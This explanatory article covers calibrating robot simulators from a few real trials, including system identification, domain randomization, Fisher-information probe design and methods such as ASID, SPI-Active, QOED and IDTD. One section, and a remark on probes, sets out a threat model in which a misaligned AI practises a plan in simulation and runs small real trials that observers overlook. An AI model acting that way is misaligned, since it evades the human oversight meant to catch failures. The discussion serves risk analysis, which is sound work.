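# Calibrating simulators with a few real-world trials

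## What calibrating a simulator means and why it matters for AI risk

Calibrating a simulator means adjusting its parameters until its predictions match measurements of the real system. A simulator here is a program that predicts how a system will respond to actions, and its parameters are numbers that it needs but may have wrong, such as a mass, a friction coefficient or the gain of a motor. Control engineers have calibrated models of factories and aircraft for more than half a century. Robotics has lately taken the practice furthest, because many robots now learn skills in simulation and then have to use them on hardware. Real trials take time, wear out equipment and can hurt people, while simulated trials are much easier to run, so it matters how few real trials are enough for calibration. That number also matters in an argument about whether a dangerous AI system would reveal itself by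 practising.

### A robot and a drawer

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a robot arm with seven joints to open a cabinet drawer. Their simulator contained a model of the arm and the cabinet. At each time step it took the current state of both, together with the motion the robot had commanded, and computed the state a moment later. In symbols,

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\xi(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

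where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $\xi$ stands for all the parameters. Here $\xi$ included the damping of each robot joint, the resistance of the drawer and the friction of its handle. The team began with guesses for all of these.

A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. The drawer policy took in the seven joint angles and the handle's position, and put out a velocity for each joint and a command to the gripper. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward was for reaching the handle, lining up the fingers and pulling the drawer open. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish, in simulation or in reality.

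On the real arm, the policy reached the handle and began to pull, but it could not reproduce the motion it had learned. The gripper tilted, one finger pushed too hard on the handle from below, and the force spread the fingers apart. This loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to reality is called the sim-to-real gap. (Many authors write "reality gap", often to mean the mismatch that causes the loss.) The team then recorded three real rollouts, adjusted the simulator until simulated rollouts resembled them, and trained the policy again. After this one adjustment, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 test trials.

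Twenty successes in twenty trials are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, and the result covers only one task on one kind of arm. The ratio of real to simulated experience is more striking, because the team used 192,000 simulated samples to interpret three real rollouts, with 9,600 samples in each of 20 simulator updates.

Wrong parameter values are only one source of the gap between simulation and reality. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), also lists physical effects that the simulator omits and the approximations that computers make when they solve equations of motion in small steps. Friction is a common source of error. If the simulator has too little of it, the policy may send commands too weak to get the real robot moving. A learner can also exploit a simulator's faults and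 come to depend on behaviour that no real object would show.

### Three responses to the gap

One response is to estimate the parameters. Engineers call this system identification: estimating a model of a system, or its parameters, from recorded inputs and outputs. In its simplest form it looks for the values that make simulated and real motion agree most closely,

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left\| s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2 .$$

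*AdaDexTrack* (2026), a method for training robots in dexterous manipulation, gives a simple example of calibration. Its developers drove the real robot's joints back and forth with sine-wave commands at several frequencies and amplitudes. A search program then tried different stiffness and damping values for the simulated joints and kept those that best reproduced the recorded motion.

Domain randomization takes a different route. The designer draws the parameters at random for each simulated run, and trains one policy to do well on average across all of them:

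$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ J(\theta, \xi) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable weights, $J(\theta,\xi)$ is its expected total reward in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $p(\xi)$ is the distribution from which the designer draws those parameters. If the real system lies inside that distribution, the policy has a fair chance of coping with it, and the designer may need no real data. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes this as the most widely adopted sim-to-real technique, but notes that the designer can vary only the parameters the simulator exposes, and only through the simulator's built-in equations.

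Varying a simulator's parameters too widely can also hinder learning. In a simulated version of the drawer task, Chebotar and colleagues varied the sideways position of the cabinet. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the policy learned to open the drawer. As they raised the standard deviation towards 10 centimetres, the policies still learned to reach for the handle but never opened the drawer. In a second task, swinging a peg on a rope into a hole, a wide distribution produced many instances with no solution, because the peg was too large for the hole or the rope too short.

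Adaptive domain randomization combines the two ideas. The designer starts with a distribution of parameters, trains a policy on it, runs the policy in reality, and uses the recordings to move or reshape the distribution before training again. The drawer experiment worked this way. In the simulated version, when the team placed the target cabinet 15 centimetres from its position in training, a narrow distribution shifted to the new position in three rounds; at 22 centimetres, it took five. Muratore and colleagues note that every update requires expensive data from the real robot.

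*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares measurement with randomization for a learner with a small budget of real trials, using a pendulum whose mass and length the learner did not know. Scores were negative, with values nearer zero better. A policy trained on the wrong initial guesses scored −771. Training over the whole plausible range, which contained the true values, raised the score only to −749. Ten rollouts of random pushes, followed by training at the estimated values, raised it to −344, and forty more rollouts made almost no difference. Once the learner had any measurements, randomizing widely around the estimate made the policy worse.

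This is good evidence for measuring first, but the test case was very favourable. The "real" pendulum was a second simulator that obeyed the same equations, with two unknown numbers and some sensor noise. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to help more when the simulator's equations have the wrong form. Many teams combine the two approaches. *AdaDexTrack*, for example, measures first, then randomizes the robot's parameters slightly and the parameters of the objects it handles much more.

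### From process plants to parallel simulators

Lotfi Zadeh coined the term "system identification" in 1956, according to Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification*. Control engineers were then learning to design controllers from mathematical models, but they had no adequate model for many industrial processes. *System Identification*, a 1970 survey by Åström and Eykhoff, described a problem that roboticists would still recognise, which is that engineers often lack particular parameters even when they know the equations in principle. Unlike people in other fields with the same problem, control engineers could often experiment on the system to get the missing knowledge.

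The survey adopted Zadeh's scheme, which defines an identification problem by three choices: a class of models, a class of input signals, and a criterion for deciding when a model is equivalent to the real process. For the drawer, these would be the simulator with all its possible settings, the arm's motions, and the measure of disagreement between simulated and real recordings. Åström and Eykhoff also observed that engineers often had to experiment while a plant was in production, using disturbances so small that output hardly suffered. They found practically no general answers on how to plan such experiments or when to stop.

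Åström and Eykhoff's survey, published in *Automatica* in 1971, gave some order to what they had called a bag of tricks. During the 1970s the field's aim shifted from finding the true system to finding the best approximation within a chosen class of models. Lennart Ljung's 1987 textbook, which became the standard reference, made the model's intended use central to every decision about the experiment.

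By 1986, roboticists were using linear regression to fit the masses and inertias of robot arms. Muratore and colleagues credit Jakobi and co-workers with what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer, in 1995, which relied on adding random noise to simulated sensors and motors. Greater computing power later made much faster simulation practical. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes simulators that run thousands of environments in parallel. One of them, Isaac Gym, runs both the physics and the training on a single graphics processor (GPU), and its developers reported speeds a hundred to a thousand times those of earlier pipelines. The time needed to train a four-legged robot to walk in simulation fell to minutes. Greater computing power also helped with fitting. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*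 (2026) explains that researchers can now treat the simulator as a black box, try many parameter values and keep the ones that match real-world data.

AI systems have begun to do some of this work themselves. Using real data to build or correct a simulator is called real-to-sim. *Physical AI* reports an experiment in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built simulated scenes from video of a robot's workspace and wrote control programs in them. The programs succeeded at 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and at 8 of those 10 on real arms. A harder benchmark required agents to rebuild both a scene and the behaviour in it from video. The best of nine agent systems succeeded at 25.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 58.8 per cent for reconstructions made with human help.

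### The calibration loop

The procedure is to choose the unknowns, design a probe, run it, fit the simulator, train a policy in simulation and check the policy in reality. If the check fails, the engineer repeats the procedure. A probe is a real trial run mainly to gather calibration data rather than to accomplish the task. Sending sine waves to a joint is a probe, whereas the three drawer rollouts were attempts at the task that also supplied data. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) used a compact version of the procedure for legged robots. It recorded a robot's legs moving in the air, fitted a small set of parameters until the simulated legs moved similarly, trained a walking policy and ran it on the hardware with no further training.

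Which parameters to calibrate depends partly on the task. Muratore and colleagues note that the mass of an idealised rolling ball has no effect on its motion. The length of a pendulum, however, is crucial to balancing it. A parameter left out of the calibration keeps its guessed value, but each one included needs data to estimate it.

The probe has to supply those data. Parameters are identifiable if the recordings could single out their true values, either in principle or given the actual noise and number of trials. An engineer can learn little about sliding friction from a grasp that never slips, or about how fast a motor can respond from slow movements. In the peg task, Chebotar and colleagues found that joint compliance (springiness) and joint damping had somewhat opposite effects, so an error in one could hide an error in the other. Engineers can use Fisher information, which measures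 how strongly the data depend on the parameters, to compare probes before running them.

Violent motions tend to make the probe informative, but they may also break the robot. Fitting then yields either a single best set of parameter values or a posterior, which is the probability distribution over parameter values given the real data. Fitting cannot correct a structural error, a mismatch that no choice of parameter values can remove. *Physical AI* gives the hypothetical example of a robot that opens kitchen drawers in simulation but stalls on real ones, because the real drawers have a soft-close damper that the simulated drawer lacks. Adjusting the simulator's friction parameter cannot make up for the missing damper.

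After training, engineers need fresh trials to check the simulator. Recordings used to fit it cannot show that the fit is accurate, and Ljung warns that a sufficiently flexible model will always match the data used to fit it. The check also matters for counting real-world trials accurately. Roboticists often call a transfer "zero-shot" when the policy had no further training on the real robot, but the engineers may have used real trials to identify parameters or choose among policies.

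### The dispute about AI risk

A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. Some optimists about AI risk argue that such a system could not think up an ambitious plan and carry it out straight away, because reality contains too many details to work out in advance. It would need long trial and error, which would give people time to see its failures and intervene. The counterargument is that the AI could do most of its practice in simulation, using a few real trials to set the simulator's parameters. This would require a simulator whose structure was close enough to reality that setting its parameters from measurements could correct the remaining errors. For many plans, it would have to model organisations and people as well as machines. A few small trials would have to reveal the parameters on which success depends, even where the plan pushes the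 real system much harder than the trials did. Observers would have to overlook those trials or mistake them for something ordinary. The plan would also have to work despite any error left in the simulator, since a failed first attempt might alert everybody. Robots opening drawers meet some of these conditions, but they do so while watched by engineers who want them to succeed, and it is an open question whether a hostile system could meet all of the conditions at once.

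## Designing real trials that reveal the unknown parameters

A robot measures the force needed to push a box across a table at a steady speed. The force equals the box's weight multiplied by its coefficient of friction, so a box twice as heavy with half the coefficient would need the same force. Fifty more pushes would measure this product more precisely but leave the two factors as uncertain as before. Lifting the box once would give its weight, and dividing the pushing force by the weight would then give the coefficient.

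When an engineer can run only a few trials, the choice of trials usually matters more than their number, because a different trial can expose a parameter that the first one left hidden, while repeating the first only averages out noise. Many engineers still choose trials by hand. *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of how the gains of a robot's joint controllers affect learning, used a small sine wave that moved all the joints together for four seconds. Such a simple probe can work well when each motor has a few parameters of its own and a sensor on its own joint. But a walking robot may have fifty unknown parameters with overlapping effects, so it is hard to guess which motions will distinguish them.

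### Identifiability and Fisher information

Engineers call a parameter structurally identifiable if perfect recordings would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the short, noisy recordings they can get are enough. In the pushing trial, the friction coefficient is not structurally identifiable because it affects the force only through its product with the weight. A parameter that only shifts the box by a tenth of a millimetre is structurally identifiable, but measuring it with a camera accurate to one millimetre would take a great many recordings.

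The Fisher information matrix expresses both problems in numbers. Write $\tau$ for the recording of a trial, $\pi$ for the policy that chooses the robot's actions during it, and $p_\xi(\tau \mid \pi)$ for the probability density of that recording when the parameters have the values $\xi$. The matrix is

$$F(\xi,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\nabla_\xi \log p_\xi(\tau\mid\pi)\;\nabla_\xi \log p_\xi(\tau\mid\pi)^{\top}\right].$$

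The gradient is large when a slight change in a parameter would make the recording much more or less probable. The expectation averages over the recordings the trial might produce.

This expression is awkward to compute for a real robot. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, simplify it by assuming that the simulator predicts each next state correctly apart from random Gaussian noise:

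$$s_{t+1}=f_\xi(s_t,a_t)+w_t,\qquad w_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The logarithm of the recording's probability is then a constant minus $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t\|s_{t+1}-f_\xi(s_t,a_t)\|^2$. The policy's own choices drop out when we differentiate, because they do not depend on the parameters. If $J_t=\partial f_\xi(s_t,a_t)/\partial\xi$ denotes the sensitivity of the predicted next state to each parameter, the gradient is $\sigma^{-2}\sum_t J_t^{\top}w_t$. Noise at one time step is independent of noise at another, so the cross terms average to zero, and what remains is

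$$F=\frac{1}{\sigma^{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t J_t^{\top}J_t\right].$$

Each diagonal entry of $F$ is the sum of one parameter's squared sensitivities over the trial. Each off-diagonal entry is the sum of the products of two parameters' sensitivities, and it is large when both parameters alter the predictions in the same pattern. An engineer can estimate these entries without the robot by changing one parameter at a time in the simulator and measuring how far the predicted states move.

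The Cramér–Rao bound connects the matrix to the accuracy of calibration. For $T$ independent repetitions of a trial, the covariance of any unbiased estimate $\hat\xi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\xi)\succeq \frac{1}{T}F^{-1},$$

so the variance of the estimate of parameter $i$ is at least the $i$-th diagonal entry of $F^{-1}$, divided by $T$. Four times as many repetitions can halve the standard error at best. If $F$ is singular, as it is for the steady push, some combination of parameters has no effect on the recording, and no value of $T$ helps.

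The bound assumes that the simulator's equations have the right form. Maximum-likelihood estimation approaches the bound as the data grow, but with one short recording the actual error may be considerably larger. Many fitting procedures also bias the estimates towards the manufacturer's values, and the bound in this form does not cover biased estimates. Engineers mostly use it to compare probes, where a rough ranking is enough.

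### Mass and damping

*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* works through the smallest case in which two parameters hide each other. A force pushes an object while damping resists its motion. With $u_t$ for the force and $v_t$ for the velocity, the state $x$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t-c\,v_t+w_t,$$

where $b$ is the object's responsiveness to force, which is greater for a lighter object, and $c$ is the damping. The sensitivity to $b$ is simply $u_t$, and the sensitivity to $c$ is $-v_t$. The Fisher information therefore has the entries

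$$F_{bb}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t^2,\qquad F_{cc}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t v_t^2,\qquad F_{bc}=-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t v_t .$$

Suppose the robot pushes steadily in one direction. Force and velocity stay positive together, so the products $u_tv_t$ all add up and the off-diagonal entry is large. An engineer who overestimates the damping can then keep the predictions right by overestimating the responsiveness as well. If the fit has settled on a value $\hat c$ for the damping, the best matching value of $b$ is wrong on average by

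$$\mathbb{E}[\hat b]-b=(\hat c-c)\,\frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}.$$

Suppose that in one trial both diagonal entries are 100 and the off-diagonal entry has size 95 (its sign does not affect the variances). An error of one unit in the damping then produces an error of 0.95 in the responsiveness. Inverting the matrix gives a variance bound of $100/(100^2-95^2)$, or about 0.103, for each parameter. In a second trial the diagonal entries are still 100 but the off-diagonal entry is 10. The same error in damping now shifts the responsiveness by only 0.1, and the variance bound falls to about 0.0101. An engineer would have to repeat the first trial ten or eleven times to match one run of the second.

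Pushing harder helps less than designing a better trial. Doubling the force also doubles the velocity, which multiplies every entry of the matrix by four and cuts the variance bound from 0.103 to 0.026. To match the second trial, the robot would have to push about 3.2 times as hard. Alternating strong pushes with periods of weak force works better because the object responds mainly to force at some moments and mainly to damping at others.

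The IDTD paper simulated both kinds of trial and fitted the two parameters to each recording. Both fitted models reproduced their recordings almost down to the noise level, so an engineer looking only at the match to the calibration data could not have told them apart. But the model fitted to the sustained push had badly wrong parameters and predicted a new motion poorly, while the model fitted to the alternating trial recovered both parameters and predicted the motion well.

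### Choosing what to optimise

With more than two parameters, comparing matrices entry by entry is impractical, so the designer has to reduce $F$ to a single score before a computer can search for a good trial. Optimal experiment design, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, offers several scores. The table shows these scores for the two trials above.

| Measure | Off-diagonal 95 | Off-diagonal 10 | Better when |
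|---|---|---|---|
| Total information, $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ | 200 | 200 | higher |
| Total variance bound, $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$ | 0.205 | 0.0202 | lower |
| Log-determinant, $\log\det F$ | 6.88 | 9.20 | higher |
| Smallest eigenvalue of $F$ | 5 | 90 | higher |
| Schur complement, each parameter | 9.75 | 99 | higher |

The trace of $F$ cannot be used to distinguish the trials because it excludes the off-diagonal entries. The trace of $F^{-1}$, called the A-optimality criterion, is the sum of the variance bounds of all the parameters. This sum depends on the units. Measuring a mass in grams instead of kilograms makes its variance a million times larger, so the search will choose trials almost entirely to reduce that variance.

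The log-determinant (D-optimality) measures the volume of the region of uncertainty around the estimate. Changing the parameters' units doesn't change how it ranks trials, but a trial can score well by measuring some parameters very precisely and neglecting others. The smallest eigenvalue (E-optimality) measures the information about the worst-determined combination of parameters. Maximising it guards against leaving any combination completely undetermined, but improvements to other combinations don't raise the score.

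The Schur complement gives each parameter its own score. It starts from the information about parameter $i$ and subtracts whatever the other parameters could imitate:

$$S_i=F_{ii}-F_{i,\text{rest}}\,F_{\text{rest},\text{rest}}^{-1}\,F_{\text{rest},i}.$$

For the sustained push this is $100-95^2/100=9.75$, so not knowing the damping removes more than nine tenths of the apparent information about the responsiveness. The reciprocal $1/S_i$ is the variance bound for parameter $i$, so $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})=\sum_i 1/S_i$. A-optimality, which minimises this trace, therefore already penalises overlap between parameters, but it does not distinguish a trial that separates them from one that only excites the system more strongly.

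### Designing the probe in a rough simulator

All these scores depend on the true parameter values, which are what the engineer is trying to find. Memmel and colleagues get round the circularity by designing a probe that works reasonably well across the whole plausible range. Their method, ASID, starts by training an exploration policy entirely in simulation. Its reward has nothing to do with the eventual task, and reinforcement learning looks for

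$$\pi_{\text{exp}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q_0}\left[\mathrm{tr}\left(F(\xi,\pi)^{-1}\right)\right],$$

where $q_0$ is a distribution over the values the parameters might have. The robot runs this policy in reality for a single episode. A search program then replays the recorded actions in the simulator under many parameter values and concentrates on those that reproduce the real motion. Finally, the team trains a separate policy for the task in the corrected simulator and transfers it to the robot with no further practice.

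The method assumes that learning to measure the unknown parameters requires a less accurate simulator than learning the task. Memmel and colleagues give the example of a robot that must hit a ball of unknown mass to a particular spot. The right force depends on the mass, so a policy trained with the wrong mass will almost certainly miss. But nearly any contact between the arm and the ball is enough to find the mass, and the robot can learn to make contact in a rough simulator.

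*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) points out that when a linear control system is identified offline, before the controller goes to work, the exploration policy need not be related to the optimal one. An informative trial can therefore look unlike an attempt at the task. This matters to the dispute about AI risk because people watching for failed attempts at a plan might not recognize the trials that inform it.

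The claim has exceptions. In one of ASID's simulated tests, a table had three surfaces with different friction, and the arm had to knock the ball onto each one to measure its friction. Training in a simulator that badly underestimated the friction could produce a stroke too weak to reach the far side, and the trial would then reveal nothing about the surface there. The calculation also covers only parameters that the simulator contains, so the score would not steer the robot towards a trial that exposed a missing mechanism.

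The learned probes were often sensible. To find a rod's centre of mass, the robot pushed both ends and observed how the rod turned each way. With a laptop whose hinge might not work, the exploration policy touched the laptop in 80 per cent of runs, against 20 per cent for simpler methods. The team also compared ASID with an algorithm that seeks out situations its learned models disagree about. The test used a table with one ball of unknown friction and three irrelevant balls. The other algorithm knocked the irrelevant balls about because their movements were new to it, while ASID's policy targeted the ball with unknown friction.

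ASID tested the whole procedure on a real robot arm with two tasks. In the first, the robot had to pick up a rod with a hidden weight inside and balance it on a ledge. ASID succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts, while a policy trained by domain randomization, without any real trials, failed all 9. In the second, the robot shot a puck along a waxed board into a target zone. ASID succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for domain randomization. The puck pushed the wax aside as it slid, which changed the friction slightly after every shot, so even a perfect calibration would soon have become inaccurate.

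These samples are small. If the methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one on the rod task would arise by chance about 1% of the time, and one as large as the gap on the shuffleboard task nearly 20% of the time. The rod results also varied with the position of the weight. ASID balanced the rod in 3 of 3 attempts with the weight on the right and 2 of 3 with it on the left, but only 1 of 3 when the centre of mass was near the middle. Memmel and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the recordings, which the designed probe had reduced but not removed, and which left the simulator too inaccurate for the task.

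Domain randomization is also a weak comparison for judging the probe, because it used no real data. The simulated tests are fairer because they compare the probe with calibration from random movements. With the weight at either end, the rod stayed level after ASID's probe but tipped noticeably after random movements. With the weight near the middle, it tilted about six times as far after random movements as after the probe. In a task that involved striking a ball, the designed probe raised the success rate from about 11 to 28 per cent. This supports choosing the trial carefully, though the robot still missed most of its shots.

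### Informative trials for walking robots

A robot arm on a bench can explore fairly freely, but a legged robot falls over if it moves erratically. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea for a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying a 4.7-kilogram load, about a third of the robot's weight. Its method, SPI-Active, has two stages.

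In the first stage, the robot performs hand-designed motions and some existing walking routines. CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm for this kind of fitting, adjusts the simulated robot's mass, centre of mass, inertia and motor strength until the simulated motion matches the recordings. These first estimates then replace the unknown true values in the formula for $F$.

In the second stage, a computer searches for the trial that minimises $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$. A walking policy that the team has already trained controls the legs, and the search varies only the commands to that policy for speed, turning, body tilt and which of four gaits to use. A penalty for falling discourages dangerous sequences. The robot carries out the chosen sequence, which takes about 40 seconds, and the search program fits the parameters again. The whole procedure uses the first-stage recordings and this sequence,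 with a motion-capture system tracking the robot's body.

Sobanbabu and colleagues report that the robot's error on a task was 42 to 63 per cent lower than with a policy trained with the manufacturer's parameters and the added load. The next table gives the error relative to that uncalibrated policy, which is set at 1.00.

| Task on the real Go2 | Wide domain randomization | First stage only | Both stages |
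|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward 0.85 m | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn 135° | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Follow tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The headline range leaves out tilting, where the error fell by only 27 per cent. Yet tilting gives the clearest evidence for designing the trial, because nearly all of the gain came from the second stage. The hand-designed motions in the first stage had hardly helped, probably because they did little to excite the parameters that govern tilt. On the forward jump, much of the gain had already come from the first stage.

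Part of the second stage's benefit might have come from collecting more data. To check this on the forward jump, the team ran a version whose second stage used random commands. The designed commands gave a smaller error in the length of the jump, about 3.6 centimetres. The other tasks had no such check. The team also applied the first stage to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, and reduced its error in following speed commands by 13 per cent. They did not try the second stage on it, citing the number of parameters and the danger of a fall.

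In the designed trials, the robot moved faster than in the alternatives and used more high-torque gaits such as pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. Vigorous motion produces large sensitivities, so minimising $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$ tends to favour it unless the score penalises it.

The fitted parameters were only partly right. The estimated mass rose by about 2.4 kilograms after the engineers attached the 4.7-kilogram load. The centre of mass moved backwards and downwards, as expected, but two of the inertia values rose by more than the position of the load could explain. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect overfitting, or parameters that compensate for each other because the robot had not rolled and pitched enough. The simulator still predicted new motions better and produced better policies. Errors that cancel in the motions a robot uses can be harmless as long as it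 keeps to those motions.

### Setting aside parameters that the data cannot determine

One way to handle overlapping parameters is to measure only some of them. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot decide during exploration which parameters it can realistically learn. Its method, QOED, first estimates the parameters and computes the matrix $F$. It then splits $F$ into eigenvectors, each a combination of parameters, and eigenvalues, which measure how much information the trial gives about each combination. QOED drops the combinations with very small eigenvalues, then picks a compact set of individual parameters that feature strongly in the remaining combinations and do not duplicate one another.

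The discarded parameters still affect the motion. For example, someone who lifts a cube by its sides needs to allow for friction when judging its weight. Yu and colleagues therefore score a trial by the Schur complement of the selected set, which counts only information from effects that the discarded parameters could not also produce. They proved that the resulting policy collects at least a fixed fraction of the greatest total information available, so long as the discarded parameters carry limited information and overlap only partly with the selected ones.

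Across several simulated robots, QOED predicted motion with 22 per cent less error than a version that ignored the discarded parameters, and 35 per cent less than a version that maximised total information about all the parameters, but the methods hardly differed in their average parameter error. This appears to be because a few parameters have most of the influence. On the G1 humanoid, QOED selected 16 of 119 parameters, and errors in those 16 accounted for about 53 per cent of the prediction error.

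A real arm then had to estimate the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick up the one with the highest friction, and balance the stack it carried. An error of two centimetres in the centre of mass was enough to topple the stack. Yu and colleagues report success in 89 per cent of attempts, compared with 8 to 42 per cent for three variants of the method. The gap is large, but the 8 and 42 per cent figures need some caution, because the paper describes six attempts at each of three arrangements and neither figure corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 18. In outdoor tests with a wheeled robot, QOED spent about half of its exploration time on mass and friction, whereas two variants spent nearly 90 per cent of theirs on those parameters and were slow to detect a broken axle or the drag of a trailer.

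### Separating every parameter

IDTD takes the opposite approach and tries to make every parameter distinguishable at some point in the trial. It divides a ten-second trial into five segments. For each segment $s$ it computes the Fisher information $F^{(s)}$ and scores each parameter by

$$d_i^{(s)}=\frac{S_i(F^{(s)})}{\left(F^{(s)}_{ii}\right)^{\alpha_i}} .$$

With $\alpha_i=1$, the score is the fraction of the information about parameter $i$ that remains after accounting for the effects of the other parameters. For the sustained push, this fraction is 0.0975 however hard the robot pushes. With $\alpha_i=0$, the score is the plain Schur complement, which increases with more vigorous motion. The developers used values of 0.7 or more to give vigour a small influence on the score. Each parameter's score comes from the segment that separates it best from the others, and the computer searches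 for commands that maximise the sum of the logarithms of these scores. A parameter that no segment separates has a score near zero and a very negative logarithm, so the sum stays low until the search finds commands that separate it.

The developers tested the method on three simulated robots whose true parameters they knew. The table shows the average error in the parameters, as a percentage of the range searched. "Ordinary commands" means moving in each direction for a set time, without optimising the trial.

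| Robot (unknown parameters) | IDTD | SPI-Active | Smallest eigenvalue | QOED | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, four-legged (50) | 7.31 | 10.28 | 13.54 | 36.65 | 11.20 |
| G1, humanoid (68) | 1.28 | 3.72 | 5.15 | 2.33 | 10.50 |
| Crazyflie, drone (17) | 2.11 | 2.79 | 1.59 | 4.00 | 2.66 |

*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* reports that its method, IDTD, reduces error by an average of 39.6 per cent relative to "the strongest prior active-exploration baseline". This figure matches the average reduction relative to SPI-Active on the three robots, but QOED did better than SPI-Active on the humanoid. On the drone, maximising the smallest eigenvalue gave the lowest error of any method, including IDTD, although the confidence intervals overlap. Compared with the best rival on each robot, IDTD reduces error by about 14 per cent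 on average. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to QOED, which does not try to measure every parameter.

If all the assumptions held and the scaling of the parameters matched the measure of error, nothing could do better than exactly minimising $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$, the total variance that the engineer wants to reduce. In practice, the computer evaluates $F$ at guessed parameter values and finds only an approximate minimum. Separating the parameters may give some protection against these faults. Setting every $\alpha_i$ to zero raised the error on the Go2 from 7.31 to 22.68 per cent, which supports this explanation.

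The table also shows that optimised trials do not always beat ordinary commands. SPI-Active's designed trial was slightly better than ordinary commands on the Go2, slightly worse on the drone and much better only on the humanoid. The developers then trained walking policies for the simulated Go2 using each set of estimates. With the uncalibrated parameters, the robot fell in 22.4 per cent of trials. Calibrating from ordinary commands reduced this to 2.6 per cent, SPI-Active to 1.8 per cent and IDTD to 0.7 per cent. Calibrating with ordinary commands therefore prevented most of the falls, and good trial design prevented many of the rest.

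Results were similar on a real humanoid, the Booster K1. The developers fitted 60 motor and joint parameters and tested them on motions they had not used for fitting. Prediction error fell by 14.4 per cent with IDTD, 11.9 per cent with ordinary commands, and 10.0 per cent with SPI-Active. The better predictions led to only limited improvement in control. The developers suggest that the robot's own sensors could not reveal enough of its parameters. They had no external cameras to track the body, a gap that different motions could not have filled, and had to leave its mass and inertia out of the calibration.

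### Matching the trial to the task

QOED selects parameters that the data can reveal, and IDTD tries to reveal them all. Neither method asks directly which errors would spoil the task. Suppose that a small parameter error $e$ increases the cost of performing the task by $\tfrac12 e^{\top}He$, where the matrix $H$ (the Hessian of the cost) describes how sharply the cost rises in each direction. If the estimate is as accurate as the Cramér–Rao bound allows, the expected extra cost after one trial is

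$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\left(H F^{-1}\right).$$

A designer who minimises this quantity will accept high uncertainty about a parameter that hardly affects the task. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* derives both matrices for a linear system with one unknown parameter. When the robot explores using the optimal controller, perhaps with a small probing signal added, the formula for $F$ closely resembles the formula for $H$. This suggests that performing the task tends to reveal the errors that matter to it, which may help explain why three attempts at opening a drawer were enough for Chebotar and colleagues. However, nobody has the optimal controller before calibration, and a poor first attempt may never reach the part of the task where the important parameters have an effect.

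The mass-and-damping example shows how much the task can change the ranking of trials. If units are chosen so that force and velocity are numerically equal during the sustained push, the object's response to another such push depends only on $b-c$, the responsiveness minus the damping. The trial that could not separate the two parameters estimates this difference with a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.018 for the trial that could, so it is the better trial to run for predicting more sustained pushes.

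When the robot brakes the same object, the force opposes the motion and the response depends on the sum $b+c$. After the sustained push, that sum has a variance of 0.40, about eighteen times the 0.022 left by the trial that separates the parameters. A simulator calibrated only on pushes would predict every further push correctly, so an engineer might not discover the error until the robot first tried to stop the object.

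## Fitting the simulator to the recorded trials

A robot launches a puck at 2 m/s across a level table, and the puck slides 0.68 m before it stops. If friction is the only force slowing the puck, and that force doesn't depend on speed, the puck decelerates at a constant rate $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². It therefore slides a distance $d=v^2/(2\mu g)$, and rearranging gives

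$$\mu=\frac{v^2}{2gd}=\frac{2^2}{2\times 9.81\times 0.68}\approx 0.30 .$$

To reach a target 1.5 m away, the puck needs a launch speed of $\sqrt{2\mu g\times 1.5}$, or about 2.97 m/s. The engineer can calculate this speed without having launched a puck that fast.

One probe is enough to determine one unknown here, provided the equation is right. If the table has an unnoticed downhill slope of one degree, gravity cancels part of the friction and the true coefficient is about 0.317. The calculated launch still works downhill because the same slope acts on both shots, but an uphill shot stops about 16 cm short. If friction changed with speed, no single value of $\mu$ would be right for both launches.

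An error in measuring the probe slide makes the puck miss the target. Suppose the camera reads 0.71 m when the puck slid 0.68 m. The estimate of $\mu$ falls to 0.287, the robot launches the puck at 2.91 m/s, and the puck stops 6 cm short. A reading of 0.65 m makes it overshoot by 7 cm. The 3 cm error more than doubles because the target distance is 2.2 times the probe distance.

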